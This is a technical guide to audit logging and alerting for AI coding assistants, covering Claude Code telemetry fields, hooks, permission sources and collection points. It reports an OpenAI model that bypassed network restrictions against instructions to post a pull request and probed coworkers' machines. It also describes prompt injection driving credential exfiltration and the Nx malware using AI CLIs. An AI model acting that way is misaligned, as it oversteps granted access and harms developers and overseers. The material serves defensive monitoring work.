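# Audit logging and anomaly alerts for AI coding assistants

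## What an AI coding assistant does on a machine and what can go wrong

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code for a developer. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. According to Valente (2026) in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, the first generation of programming assistants mostly answered questions or produced snippets, while current ones inspect a project, edit its files and run its tests until the task is complete.

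Audit logging for an AI coding assistant means keeping an audit trail, a time-ordered record from which someone else can reconstruct who did what, when, and with whose permission. A monitoring system raises an anomaly alert when something in that record looks dangerous or unusual, for example when the assistant opens a private key or contacts an unfamiliar address. Companies want both because the assistant works with the developer's own access. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command that the developer could run. The search and security company Elastic gave such assistants to hundreds of its developers and then realised that it had no record of what the assistants did. It built one, and Elastic's *13 million tool calls* reports more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines in about two months.

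### From prompt to answer

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* uses the example request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The assistant's program sends the model this prompt, along with standing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model usually runs on a vendor's servers and cannot access the developer's disk directly. It can only return output, which may include tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to do one thing, such as read a file, run a command or fetch a page.

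In the example, one sentence from the developer leads to five actions on the machine. The first tool call is to run `npm test`. The program runs it on the developer's machine and sends the output, which shows three failures, back to the model. The model's next tool calls are to read two files, then edit `auth.ts` and run the tests again, and this time they pass. The model's next reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

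Codex works in the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows that each tool call carries an identifier and that the program attaches the same identifier to the output, so a reader can match each request to its result. A single prompt can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The word "turn" has a different meaning for each product, which matters when comparing their logs. Anthropic counts every round trip to the model as a turn, so the example above has four, while Bolin counts everything from the prompt to the final answer as one turn. A safer unit is the session, one continuous run of an assistant, which contains one or more prompts and the tool calls that follow them.

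Before running a tool call, the program checks it against its settings and, depending on the mode, asks the developer for permission. The resulting permission decision is a record of whether the call was allowed or refused, and whether a person, a setting or a hook decided. The source of the decision matters because many calls are approved without a person's involvement. Claude Code's manual mode asks before file edits and shell commands. In recent versions, however, interactive terminal sessions start by default in auto mode, where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone. In the telemetry for its Cowork product, Anthropic logs each decision as an accept or a reject, along with its source.

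When the program refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result. It then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Because a refusal is often followed by another attempt, the next few log entries are worth checking.

A hook is a program, chosen by the user or company, that the assistant runs at fixed points along this path. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists points before a tool call, when a call needs a permission decision, and after a call succeeds or fails. A hook that runs before a call receives the tool's name and input and can refuse the call. In the reference's example, a short script looks for `rm -rf`, a command that deletes whole directories, and returns a denial with a reason if it finds it. Otherwise the script returns nothing, and the call still has to go through the normal permission check.

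An assistant can also use tools from MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, such as access to a database or a web browser. The model calls these tools like any others, but they run another party's code on the machine, often with fewer restrictions. Bolin points out that the sandbox in Codex (a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach) covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Before its logging project, Elastic knew only about the MCP servers that people remembered to mention. It then found more than 300 in the log, 86% of which had only one or two users each.

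Copies of these events then leave the laptop. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, Claude Code can export them through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending metrics, events and traces to a collector. A hook can also write a log file for other software to pick up. The copies usually go to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, where a company stores, searches and alerts on security logs.

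### Why endpoint security attributes the command to the developer

Most companies already run endpoint detection and response on their laptops. This security software records each program that starts, the account it runs under, and the program that started it. When an assistant runs `curl`, a standard command for fetching something from the web, the operating system starts `curl` under the developer's account, inside processes that the developer launched. Elastic calls this indistinguishable from the developer running the command.

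Software that records the whole chain of parent processes can often establish that a shell descended from the assistant's program. But in an editor such as Cursor, the developer's own terminal may descend from the same program, and the chain doesn't include the prompt, the permission decision, or the text the model had just read. Some actions start no process at all. In Ark, a small research assistant that Valente built to document how these programs work, a function inside the assistant reads files. Elastic counted roughly four file reads for every shell command, so a monitor that watches only for new commands could miss most of what an assistant does.

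### Four causes and the traces they leave

If the SIEM has logged an assistant opening a file of cloud credentials, at least four different sequences of events could have led to it.

The most mundane failure is an honest mistake. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model used internally whose shell commands kept hanging. The model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it took effect. In cases like this, the log shows the harmful command preceded by stalled or failed commands from the same task, and a reviewer can explain the mistake without information from outside the session.

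Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that steers the model away from what its user asked. It is possible because every tool result goes back to the model as input for its next decision, alongside the developer's request. An investigator can find a suspicious order of events, such as a session reading a README file from an unfamiliar project, or fetching a page, and then making tool calls unrelated to the task. Elastic's log leaves out prompts, file contents and the model's reasoning, and the company acknowledges that an injected assistant would show up there only through its actions. To prove the injection, the investigator needs the text itself, either from a saved copy or by fetching the same version again.

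When a package or MCP server is compromised, the prompt and the tool call may both be legitimate. If the assistant runs `npm install`, the log entry looks the same whether or not the package is compromised. The harm comes from a script that the package runs during installation, outside any tool call. Evidence of that script's activity is in the endpoint software's process records, network logs, and the logs of any service accessed with stolen credentials. For an MCP server, the assistant's log can show the server's name and the input it received, but only the operator of a remote server might have a record of what the server did with that input.

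The last possibility is that an assistant exceeds its instructions without anyone steering it. OpenAI describes a model that noticed a missing resource and began connecting to other live machines in its owner's part of the system, then tried machines belonging to other employees, without a good reason. The evidence of overreach is a mismatch between an action and an instruction, which a log can show only if it includes the instruction. A log without prompts can still show a weaker sign, which is a series of refused or failed calls that try different ways to reach the same goal. The line between a mistake and overreach is partly a matter of judgement, and OpenAI lists both examples together as low-severity actions that its new monitoring missed.

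### Two documented cases

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about six million weekly installs. On August 26, 2025, attackers who had stolen its publishing token released malicious versions on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The first was released at 6:32 p.m. Eastern and the affected `nx` versions were removed at 10:44 p.m., according to OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), which republishes the maintainers' advisory. An install script searched each machine for credentials and posted what it found to a new GitHub repository under the victim's account. Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity*, the company's postmortem, that the script also tried to use AI tools already on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* calls this "likely one of the first documented cases" of malware that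 used AI assistants' command-line tools in this way.

Ordinary code that copied environment variables and access tokens did most of the damage, although the AI step drew most of the attention. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis of the leaked data by the cloud-security company Wiz, counts over 1,700 users with exposed secrets and more than 2,000 distinct valid secrets. About half of the victims had an AI command-line tool installed. Some of those tools had configuration problems, almost a quarter of the interactions with Claude ended in refusal, and many searches covered only Nx's own directory. The AI step extracted data in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files in Wiz's sample contained fewer than 100 valid secrets.

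The clearest record was on GitHub. The advisory instructs victims to check their account's security log for a `repo.create` event with `s1ngularity-repository` in the repository's name, and their own disk for a leftover list of file paths. Where the script managed to start an assistant, that assistant's log should have recorded a session with a broad file search unrelated to any developer's task. The half of victims without an AI tool had no such log. Company logs did not help much either, because the repositories were often in individual users' accounts. Wiz notified more than 50 major organisations, and the vast majority said they had not known.

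The assistant can also trigger such an attack by installing the malicious package. The advisory lists AI agents and editor extensions among the less obvious ways a package gets installed. Nx's own VS Code extension fetched the latest version of `nx` to check the version number, so during those four hours merely opening the editor could run the malicious script.

In OpenAI's case, which involved no attacker, the company was testing an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, on the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement, which it had been instructed to post only to Slack, the company's chat system. Instead, it followed the contest's instructions and submitted a pull request (a proposed change to a shared code repository) on GitHub, bypassing restrictions meant to prevent outside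 access. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no figures for how often such incidents happened.

GitHub's public record contains the pull request, and a log of network connections would contain the upload. Neither would look wrong by itself, because developers open pull requests all day. A reviewer would need to see the instruction to use Slack to recognize the violation. The model also took about an hour to get through, and a session log would have shown it still trying to reach an address that its environment was meant to block.

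### Recording, alerting and blocking

A single hook can record that an action took place, alert a person after comparing the record with a rule, or block the action before it happens. People probably confuse these three purposes because one hook can serve them all.

When an assistant reads a private key, the audit log records it, and an alert may reach an analyst a few minutes later. By then, the assistant has sent the key's contents to the model, usually on another company's servers, as part of its next request. The analyst can replace the key and investigate, but only blocking the read would have kept the key on the machine. The decision to block has to be made immediately, without knowing what the session will do next.

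Recorders and blockers also fail differently. A recorder that crashes loses a log entry, but a blocker that crashes either stops the developer's work or lets the action through unchecked, and someone has to choose which in advance. Cursor lets the action proceed by default. Elastic used its hooks only to record, with a script that approves every call before writing anything to disk, because it reasoned that developers will uninstall an assistant that slows them down. That is a defensible choice for a first deployment, as long as nobody in the company believes the hook prevents harmful actions.

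OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole session, so it can catch problems that a rule for single actions would miss because each step looks acceptable on its own. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues.

If nobody monitors an audit log, it can record an attack in full and people can still notice too late. GitHub's audit log recorded the attackers' activity in the Nx repository from just after 5 p.m. on August 24, 2025, two days before the first malicious package appeared, but the maintainers didn't connect those entries to the attack until August 27.

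## Which actions and fields to record

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented case to show how a log can fail. A developer asks an assistant to summarise recent GitHub issues, one of which contains hidden instructions. The assistant reads `~/.aws/credentials`, where Amazon's command-line tools keep access keys, and sends the contents to an outside address. Nobody notices the theft for days, because the log records the read and the outgoing request as normal-looking tool calls, with nothing that connects them.

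An investigator would want to know who was running the assistant, on which machine and in which repository. They would also want to know which prompt led to the read, which tool the model called and with which arguments, who or what allowed the call, and what the call returned. The log needs at least one field for each of these. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for giving agents access to tools, has a similar list that includes what the agent attempted as well as what it accessed. Recording attempts is useful because a refused attempt to read a key can be the first sign of trouble.

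A log can contain every action and still lack the detail needed to answer any of these questions. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes action coverage rate, which measures whether the relevant actions appear in the record, from record fidelity, which measures whether each entry keeps enough fields to reconstruct what happened. A log that notes a database call but omits the query and the returned data covers the action, but a reader can't reconstruct what happened. Claude Code's default settings produce this kind of log.

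### Fields for each type of action

Every event needs a timestamp, the user, the machine, the repository, the session and an outcome. Events that result from a prompt also need that prompt's identifier. The table lists the minimum additional fields for each type of action. Its third column names the Claude Code event that supplies those fields, according to *Monitoring*, Anthropic's reference page for the product's telemetry.

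| Action | Fields to add | Claude Code event | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| File read | Full path, permission decision and its source, size of the result | `tool_result` for `Read` | Did the assistant open a sensitive file, and did it get the contents? |
| File write | Full path, permission decision and its source | `tool_result` for `Edit`, `Write` or `NotebookEdit` | Which files did it change, and who approved that? |
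| Shell command | Full command, whether the call turned the sandbox off, permission decision and its source, error type | `tool_result` for `Bash` | What ran, and under what restrictions? |
| Web fetch | Full URL, permission decision and its source | `tool_result` for the fetch tool | Which address did the assistant contact? |
| MCP call | Server name, tool name, arguments, permission decision and its source | `tool_result` | Which outside program received which data? |
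| Subagent start | Type of subagent, parent session or agent, permission decision and its source | `tool_decision` for `Agent`, then `subagent_completed` at the end | Did the assistant hand part of the task to a second one? |
| Permission change | Old mode, new mode, trigger | `permission_mode_changed` | Did the checks become weaker before the action? |
| Login | Login or logout, method, error category | `auth` | Did the account in use change, or did a login fail? |
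| Plugin installation | Plugin name and version, marketplace, trigger | `plugin_installed` | Where did new code on the machine come from? |

The first six rows all come from the same pair of events, and only the tool's name distinguishes a file read from a web fetch. A subagent is a second model loop that the assistant starts for part of a task. Claude Code has no separate event for a subagent's start, so the record of it has to be the decision to allow the `Agent` call. Cursor has a hook for subagent starts.

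### Claude Code's events, and what happens to a refused call

Claude Code emits a `tool_decision` event, with the value `accept` or `reject`, when a tool call is approved or refused. If the call runs, Claude Code emits a `tool_result` event when the tool finishes. `tool_result` repeats the decision and its source, so a rule that covers only completed calls can use that event alone. A rule that detects refusals needs `tool_decision`, because a call refused by a developer, a setting or a hook produces no `tool_result`.

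When a tool call is refused, the log may not show which file or URL it targeted. With detailed logging on, the `tool_parameters` field on `tool_decision` contains the full command for a shell call and the server and tool names for an MCP call. File paths and URLs are in a different field, `tool_input`, which exists only on `tool_result`. If a hook refuses the command `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, an analyst can read the whole command, but if it refuses a call to the `Read` tool for the same file, the analyst can see only that a read was rejected, not which file it was for.

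The company can close this gap with a hook that runs before each tool call and logs the path or URL. The hook also receives the call identifier, so the analyst can match its entry to the later rejection. Alerting on attempts to open a sensitive file, and not only on successful reads, requires the hook's log.

The source of a decision does not always show what caused it. Anthropic defines six values for this field. Four record a person's response to a permission prompt: `user_temporary` for a one-time or session-long approval, `user_permanent` for an approval that saves a rule, `user_reject` for a "No", and `user_abort` for a dismissed prompt. The value `hook` means a hook decided. The value `config` covers nearly everything else, including company policy, personal rules, command-line flags, the active permission mode, and tools that Claude Code treats as inherently safe. The event does not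 identify which of these applied.

A `config` entry can also result from an earlier human choice. When a developer in an interactive terminal grants access for the rest of the session, only that approval appears as `user_temporary`, and later calls under the same grant appear as `config`. An analyst who finds a `config` read of a credentials file should look back through the session for the approval. If the developer chose "don't ask again", the approval may be in a session from weeks before. In sessions that run without a terminal, later calls keep the `user_` value. Claude Code also logs `config` when the permission request itself fails. Versions before 2.1.216 logged these failures as `user_reject`, so counts of human refusals from before and after that upgrade are not comparable.

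The remaining events in the table describe the conditions under which tool calls happen. `permission_mode_changed` records the old and new modes, for example `default` and `bypassPermissions`, and usually what triggered the change, such as a keyboard shortcut. Starting a session in a permissive mode doesn't log this event, so it can't be used to find every session that ran in one.

`mcp_server_connection` records each time an MCP server connects, disconnects or fails to connect. It includes the scope of the configuration, which shows whether the server came from the user's own settings or from the project. A server that came with a newly cloned repository deserves more suspicion than one the developer has used for months. `plugin_installed` also matters because a plugin can add its own hooks and MCP servers. Claude Code emits this event only at installation, while `plugin_loaded` lists the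 active plugins at the start of every session. A team needs `plugin_loaded` to find plugins that developers installed before logging was turned on.

An `auth` event appears when someone completes a login or logout command, so a session that uses a stored API key should not produce one. For a fuller picture of account activity, Niemi recommends in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* also collecting Anthropic's enterprise audit logs, which cover the web interface, logins and organisation-level permission changes.

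### Joining the events

Three identifiers turn separate events into a sequence:

- `session.id` marks everything in one session. It survives when a developer closes the session and resumes it later, but the `/clear` command starts a new one.
- `prompt.id` marks everything that happened between one prompt and the next.
- `tool_use_id` marks one tool call, and is the same on `tool_decision`, `tool_result` and the data that hooks receive.

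An investigator looking into the stolen credentials could start with the `tool_result` for the file read and filter on its `prompt.id`. This returns the developer's prompt, the call that fetched the GitHub issue, the read, and the command that sent the data. `tool_use_id` pairs each decision with its result. In order, the events show that the assistant fetched outside text, opened a credentials file, and then contacted a new address, all in response to a prompt to summarise issues. This is strong circumstantial evidence, and more than the log in Chen's example provided, but it doesn't prove that the key left the machine in the request to that address or that the issue caused the theft.

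The order itself needs some care. Each event has a counter, `event.sequence`, which Niemi describes as rising steadily within each session. Anthropic's current documentation contradicts this: the counter belongs to the running process and restarts with it. After a developer resumes a session, a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one, or the same number. Investigators should sort by `event.timestamp` and use the counter only to separate events with identical times. (Gaps in the counter can also reveal lost events, a matter for the next section.)

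Claude Code's tool events don't identify the subagent that made a call, so calls from the main loop and from several subagents can appear mixed together under one prompt. Only the optional traces, which are still in beta, record a subagent's `agent_id` and the agent that started it. Traces record nested, timed operations, with a subagent's calls shown under the call that launched it. They may be worth the extra data volume for a company whose developers use subagents heavily.

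Endpoint security software records none of these identifiers. To find out what a shell command did after it started, Niemi matches the assistant's event to the endpoint's process records by time and host. The assistant's log contains the request, and the endpoint's log contains the child processes, files and network connections that followed.

### The setting that decides whether alerts work

Claude Code omits tool arguments from its logs by default. The `tool_result` event for a read of `~/.aws/credentials` then includes the tool's name, whether it succeeded, how long it took and how many bytes it returned, but not the file's path. The event for a read of `README.md` has the same fields with slightly different numbers. A rule that searches for `.aws/credentials` will therefore miss the credentials read without raising an error.

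Setting the environment variable `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` adds the arguments, including file paths, commands and URLs, as well as names that Claude Code otherwise omits or replaces with placeholders. By default, every call to an MCP server that a developer configured has the tool name `mcp_tool`, connection events omit the server's name, and plugins from third-party marketplaces appear without their names. The shell, file, URL and MCP rows of the table above therefore all depend on this variable.

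Even with the variable on, Claude Code shortens some of the data. In `tool_input`, it cuts any single value longer than 512 characters and holds the whole field to about 4,000. It keeps the full shell command, in `tool_parameters`. These limits matter differently for each type of action:

- File paths rarely approach 512 characters, so a rule on paths should lose almost nothing.
- A long URL should keep its host name, which comes near the beginning, but it may lose the end of a query string, and a query string is one place where an attacker can put stolen data.
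- An MCP call with many or very long arguments may lose the one that mattered.
- The text that the assistant writes into a file will often be cut.

The `tool_input_size_bytes` field records the size of the arguments. If this value is far above the length of the logged text, the record is incomplete. An unusually large value on a web fetch or an MCP call can be worth checking even if the record is complete.

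A missing argument can also mislead someone who reads the log later. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an absent field may mean that nothing happened, that the recorder left it out, or that an older format stored it elsewhere. A search for credential reads in March that finds nothing is reassuring only if the setting was on then. The simplest safeguard is a daily count of `tool_result` events without `tool_input`. The count should stay near zero, and if it jumps for one group of machines, the file and URL rules have probably stopped working there.

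Companies that also use Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product for general office work, can easily miss the problem. Niemi notes that Cowork emits the same events but includes tool details without requiring a setting. A rule that works in tests on Cowork data can therefore never fire for Claude Code.

Turning the variable on can put passwords and tokens in the logs, because commands and URLs can contain them. Separate settings control the logging of prompts, responses and file contents, and a later section covers what each setting exposes.

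### Identifying the person, machine and repository

When a developer signs in with a Claude account, every event includes their email address and account identifier. Many companies instead run Claude Code with a direct API key, or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry. Those sessions have no Claude account, and their only identifiers are `session.id` and `user.id`. Despite its name, `user.id` identifies an installation, not a person. It is a random value that Claude Code creates on first run and stores in a file in the home directory. If someone deletes the file, the next run creates an unrelated value.

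The company must add each user's identity to the logs itself. Claude Code attaches the contents of the variable `OTEL_RESOURCE_ATTRIBUTES` to every event, so an administrator can set `enduser.id=jdoe@example.com` there. Each user needs a different value, which requires either a separate settings file for each person or a small wrapper program that looks up the user and then starts the assistant. The value can't contain spaces, even inside quotation marks, so email addresses and employee numbers are safer than full names. Anthropic's gateway product avoids this work by adding the identity from the company's login system.

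The same variable can supply the machine's host name. The attributes Anthropic documents for Claude Code include the operating system and processor type but no host name, so a team that wants to match events to endpoint records by host has to add one. Claude Code can record the repository from version 2.1.269 onwards, through a setting that is off by default. It takes the repository from the project's `origin` remote, the address of the shared copy, and omits it if the project has no such remote.

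Like the endpoint's records, Claude Code's events carry the developer's identity whether the developer requested the action or a malicious web page triggered it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for calls that have valid credentials but no trail back to a task that a human authorised. It cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. In Claude Code's log, `prompt.id` narrows the gap by linking each call to something the developer typed, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the call served that request.

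### One complete record

After building its Cursor log, Elastic advises structuring each log line for the queries you want to run. The first version stored the user's identity and the raw data from each hook, so the command appeared under `raw.command` for some event types and `raw.tool_input.command` for others. This made dashboards and searches hard to build. The team then changed the script to copy the tool name, command, file path and MCP server to the top level of every entry, and kept the original data in a field called `raw`. Keeping the raw data also meant that when Cursor added new fields to its hooks, the log included them before anyone had updated the script.

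Claude Code's events need similar treatment. `tool_parameters` and `tool_input` arrive as strings of JSON text, so a search system cannot query the values inside them until they are parsed. Niemi's team, also at Elastic, parses both fields on arrival. It also corrects the data types of other fields, because the system had stored numbers as text and could not add or average them. The team listed moving the most useful values into their own fields as future work.

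The record below applies the lesson to a Claude Code session that uses an API key. The layout and values are illustrative. The field names inside `raw` follow Anthropic's documentation, except for the person and host fields, which the company added.

```json
{
  "schema_version": 1,
  "timestamp": "2026-10-06T14:32:08.412Z",
  "action": "file_read",
  "user": "jdoe@example.com",
  "host": "laptop-0417",
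  "repository": "https://github.com/example-org/billing-api",
  "assistant": "claude-code",
  "assistant_version": "2.1.269",
  "session_id": "8f0c2d1e-5b7a-4c39-9e64-1a2b3c4d5e6f",
  "prompt_id": "c41d7e90-3a52-4f18-b6d7-90e1f2a3b4c5",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01Example",
  "tool_name": "Read",
  "file_path": "/Users/jdoe/.aws/credentials",
  "command": null,
  "url": null,
  "mcp_server": null,
  "decision": "accept",
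  "decision_source": "config",
  "success": true,
  "duration_ms": 6,
  "result_bytes": 412,
  "raw": {
    "service.name": "claude-code",
    "service.version": "2.1.269",
    "event.name": "tool_result",
    "event.timestamp": "2026-10-06T14:32:08.412Z",
    "event.sequence": 41,
    "session.id": "8f0c2d1e-5b7a-4c39-9e64-1a2b3c4d5e6f",
    "prompt.id": "c41d7e90-3a52-4f18-b6d7-90e1f2a3b4c5",
    "user.id": "5d41c0a9e27f4b83",
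    "enduser.id": "jdoe@example.com",
    "host.name": "laptop-0417",
    "vcs.repository.url.full": "https://github.com/example-org/billing-api",
    "tool_name": "Read",
    "tool_use_id": "toolu_01Example",
    "tool_input": "{\"file_path\":\"/Users/jdoe/.aws/credentials\"}",
    "tool_input_size_bytes": 44,
    "tool_result_size_bytes": 412,
    "decision_type": "accept",
    "decision_source": "config",
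    "success": "true",
    "duration_ms": 6
  }
}
```

`schema_version` is the company's own version number for this layout. It increases whenever someone renames or moves a field, so that a reader of old records can find each field. `timestamp` is the UTC time when Claude Code logged the finished call. `action` is the company's own label for the operation, which lets one rule cover several assistants even though Claude Code and Cursor name the same operation differently.

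`user` and `host` come from the two attributes the company added. In a session with a Claude account, `user` would come from `user.email` instead. `repository` helps an analyst judge the path, since this file lies outside the billing project the developer was working on. `assistant` and `assistant_version` matter because some values change meaning between releases, as happened with failed permission requests. An analyst can use the three identifiers to find the rest of the session, the other results of the same prompt, and the matching permission decision.

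`tool_name` is Claude Code's own name for the tool, and `file_path` comes from the parsed `tool_input`. The path is written in full, without the shell's `~` shorthand for the home directory. A rule that searches for the literal text `~/.aws/credentials` would miss this record, and a rule that searches only for the full path could miss a shell command that uses `~`. `command`, `url` and `mcp_server` are null because they don't apply to a file read. Recording them as null, and leaving a field out only when the pipeline fails, makes missing fields less ambiguous.

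`decision` and `decision_source` show that the call went ahead without an approval prompt at that moment. `success` and `result_bytes` show that the tool returned 412 bytes, so an analyst should assume the model has received the key, and should replace the key. `duration_ms`, the running time in milliseconds, matters little here, but for a shell command it can help distinguish a quick check from a long transfer.

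The record doesn't show why the assistant opened the file. The developer may have asked for help with a failing deployment, in which case the read is reasonable. `prompt_id` links the record to the prompt event, but by default that event contains only the prompt's length.

### What research schemas add

Most proposed schemas record the same core information. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which defines a log format for agent sessions, for example, uses one event before a tool call and another after it, with a shared `tool_use_id`. The schemas differ in how much they record about an action's permission and causes.

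The proposals include more detail about permission than Claude Code supplies. *OpenPort Protocol* requires a stable reason code for each denial, such as `agent.scope_denied`, and keeps the approver's identity separate from the identity under which the action ran. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records which rule evaluated the call, the policy version in force, and the prompt text the approver saw. On a developer's laptop, the approver and the user are normally the same person, so a separate approver field adds little. The reason code and policy version would be more useful, because they would distinguish between decisions now grouped under the catch-all value `config`. A company can approximate them by keeping dated copies of its managed settings and having its own hooks log a reason with every refusal.

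The larger addition is a record of what caused each event. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event eight parts, from the action the model proposed to the agent that delegated the task. One part lists the sources the agent had consumed, each with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content. In the credentials case, the later events would include the fingerprint of the malicious issue. Chen and colleagues propose something similar, with labels that follow untrusted data from one step to the next. They present their sample record as an illustration that nobody has tested in production, and Surapani and colleagues say that links of this kind take more resources to record and query at scale than any other part of a log. A less demanding option is to fingerprint only the pages that an assistant fetches. An investigator could then check whether a saved copy matches the text the model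 read.

Some evidence also suggests that separate fields make investigations easier. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared structured queries with plain text search. When they looked up guardrail decisions, all of the structured query's results were correct, compared with 1.3% for text search. For delegations from one agent to another, 7.7% of the text search results were correct. Perfect scores are unsurprising because the workloads were synthetic and the fields were designed for such questions. The low figures for text search are more useful because they suggest how much irrelevant material an analyst would have to read if the log were unstructured text.

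The proposals differ on whether to log the model's own explanations. Chen's sample includes a description of the planned step, while Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models and it may contain private material. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* sensibly allows a log to include both observations, such as an exit status, and interpretations, such as the model's statement that a package is missing, but recommends keeping them separate. This applies to Claude Code's shell events, which include a `description` next to the command. The model supplies both, so an assistant compromised by prompt injection could describe a theft as a routine check. Alert rules should therefore be based on the command, not the description.

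### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions for naming event fields. Its generative AI conventions would, in principle, let one rule cover every assistant. According to OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, the operation for a tool call is `execute_tool` and the tool's name goes in `gen_ai.tool.name`. In the chat history, OpenTelemetry represents a call and its response as two parts with the same identifier.

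The field names are not yet stable. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still mark the model request span as "Development". Greptime (2026), a database company, reports changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but Claude Code's traces still use the older name, so a search for the new one would find nothing in them.

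A program can follow the OpenTelemetry conventions and still leave out tool call arguments such as paths and URLs, because OpenTelemetry marks the chat history, which contains those arguments, as "Opt-In". Claude Code uses the shared names only in its traces, where `gen_ai.tool.call.id` repeats `tool_use_id`. Anthropic lists no shared name for the permission decision.

For now, a company that monitors several assistants is better off choosing its own top-level field names, as in the record above, and translating each product's fields into them when the data arrives. If a vendor or the standard later renames a field, the company changes one line of the translation and keeps its alert rules as they are.

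## Where to collect the record and how to keep it trustworthy

A good field layout helps only if every machine records the fields and nobody can secretly change the entries afterwards. A company can collect the record at five points: the assistant's hooks, the assistant's own OpenTelemetry export, the vendor's servers (if the vendor keeps a record there), a network proxy that outgoing traffic has to pass through, and the operating system, usually through the endpoint security software the company already has.

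### What each collection point captures

The table is for setups where detailed logging is on and the vendor's log includes the full text of requests and responses. Some vendors' logs don't include the full text.

| Collection point | File read | Shell command and its child processes | Outbound connection | MCP call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Path, before the read. Misses files that a shell command opens | Full command, before it runs. Misses child processes | URL given to the fetch tool. Misses connections that scripts and packages make | Server, tool and arguments. Misses what the server did with them |
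| OpenTelemetry export | Path of a completed read. Misses the path of a refused one in Claude Code | Full command, decision and outcome. Misses child processes | URL given to the fetch tool, plus the built-in proxy's decisions in Codex. Misses most other traffic | Server, tool and arguments, sometimes shortened. Misses what the server did |
| Vendor's server-side log | Path the model requested and the text it got back. Misses reads whose contents never reached the model | Command requested and output returned. Misses child processes | URL requested and page returned. Misses all other traffic | Request and result. Misses the server's other actions |
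| Network proxy | Nothing, because a local read causes no traffic | Only the traffic that the processes cause | Destination, time and volume. Misses the full URL unless the proxy decrypts traffic | Host name of a remote server. Misses calls to a local one |
| Operating-system events | Process and path, if auditing covers that file. Misses whether the model got the contents | Every process, with its parent and arguments. Misses the prompt and the permission decision | Process and destination address. Usually misses the URL | A local server's processes, files and connections. Misses the tool's name and arguments |

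Suppose the assistant runs `python build.py` in a newly cloned repository, and the script opens `~/.aws/credentials` and posts the contents to an unfamiliar address. The hook and the OpenTelemetry export both record `python build.py`, which looks harmless. The vendor's log adds whatever the script printed. The proxy records a connection from that laptop to the address, but not the command behind it. Operating-system events show a Python process opening the credentials file and then making an outbound connection. Investigators need those events to tie the theft to a particular process, and they need the assistant's record to tie that process to a prompt.

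File auditing in the operating system adds a lot of overhead because compilers and editors open thousands of files, so a company will normally restrict it to a short list of sensitive paths. A laptop's proxy and operating system also can't record a session that runs elsewhere. GitHub Copilot, for example, includes cloud agents that run on GitHub's side, and GitHub's log may be the only record of what they do.

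### Why the assistant's own record needs a second source

Hook records and OpenTelemetry events both come from the assistant's own program. The program controls when a hook runs and what data it receives, so even the company's own hook script can only pass on what the program supplies. If a bug, a setting or a modified copy of the program leaves out an action, the rest of the log still looks normal.

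Nobody on the laptop can edit the vendor's log, and it is good evidence of what the model requested. But the tool results in it came from the program on the laptop, so it can't confirm what the machine did. The operating system and the proxy record actions without relying on the assistant. These records sometimes differ from the assistant's log, and an investigator should look into any mismatch before relying on either.

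*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes using the two kinds of record together. An endpoint alert shows that Codex did something unusual. Codex's logs then provide the original request, approval decisions, tool results and any network block, which help explain why. OpenAI gives no figures for how often this resolves a case, but its use of each record matches the table.

Someone with full control of a laptop can interfere with its operating-system events too. The proxy runs on another machine, so its record is harder to tamper with, but it has much less detail. A reasonable starting point is to use the assistant's export or hooks for detail, the existing endpoint software for child processes, and the proxy's log for destinations.

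### Elastic's Cursor deployment

Elastic collects its record with a Bash script of about 280 lines. At each hook point, the script appends one line to a log file on the laptop. Elastic's own collection software, which was already on every machine, forwards the file to the central store.

Cursor waits for a response at four of these points: before a shell command, before an MCP call, before a file read, and when a subagent starts. Elastic didn't plan to refuse any actions but still had to register for these events. The event before a file read is the only one Cursor offers for reads, and the event before a shell command captures the command before it runs.

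The script therefore prints `{"permission":"allow"}` as soon as it has read its input, before it accesses the disk. If the disk is full, the log loses a line, but the developer can keep working.

If the script crashes before it returns a response, Cursor fails open by default, letting the action proceed. An administrator can set `failClosed: true` for a hook to make Cursor block the action instead. A company that wants to record actions and also block reads of private keys should use two hooks, because the recorder should fail open and the blocking hook should fail closed.

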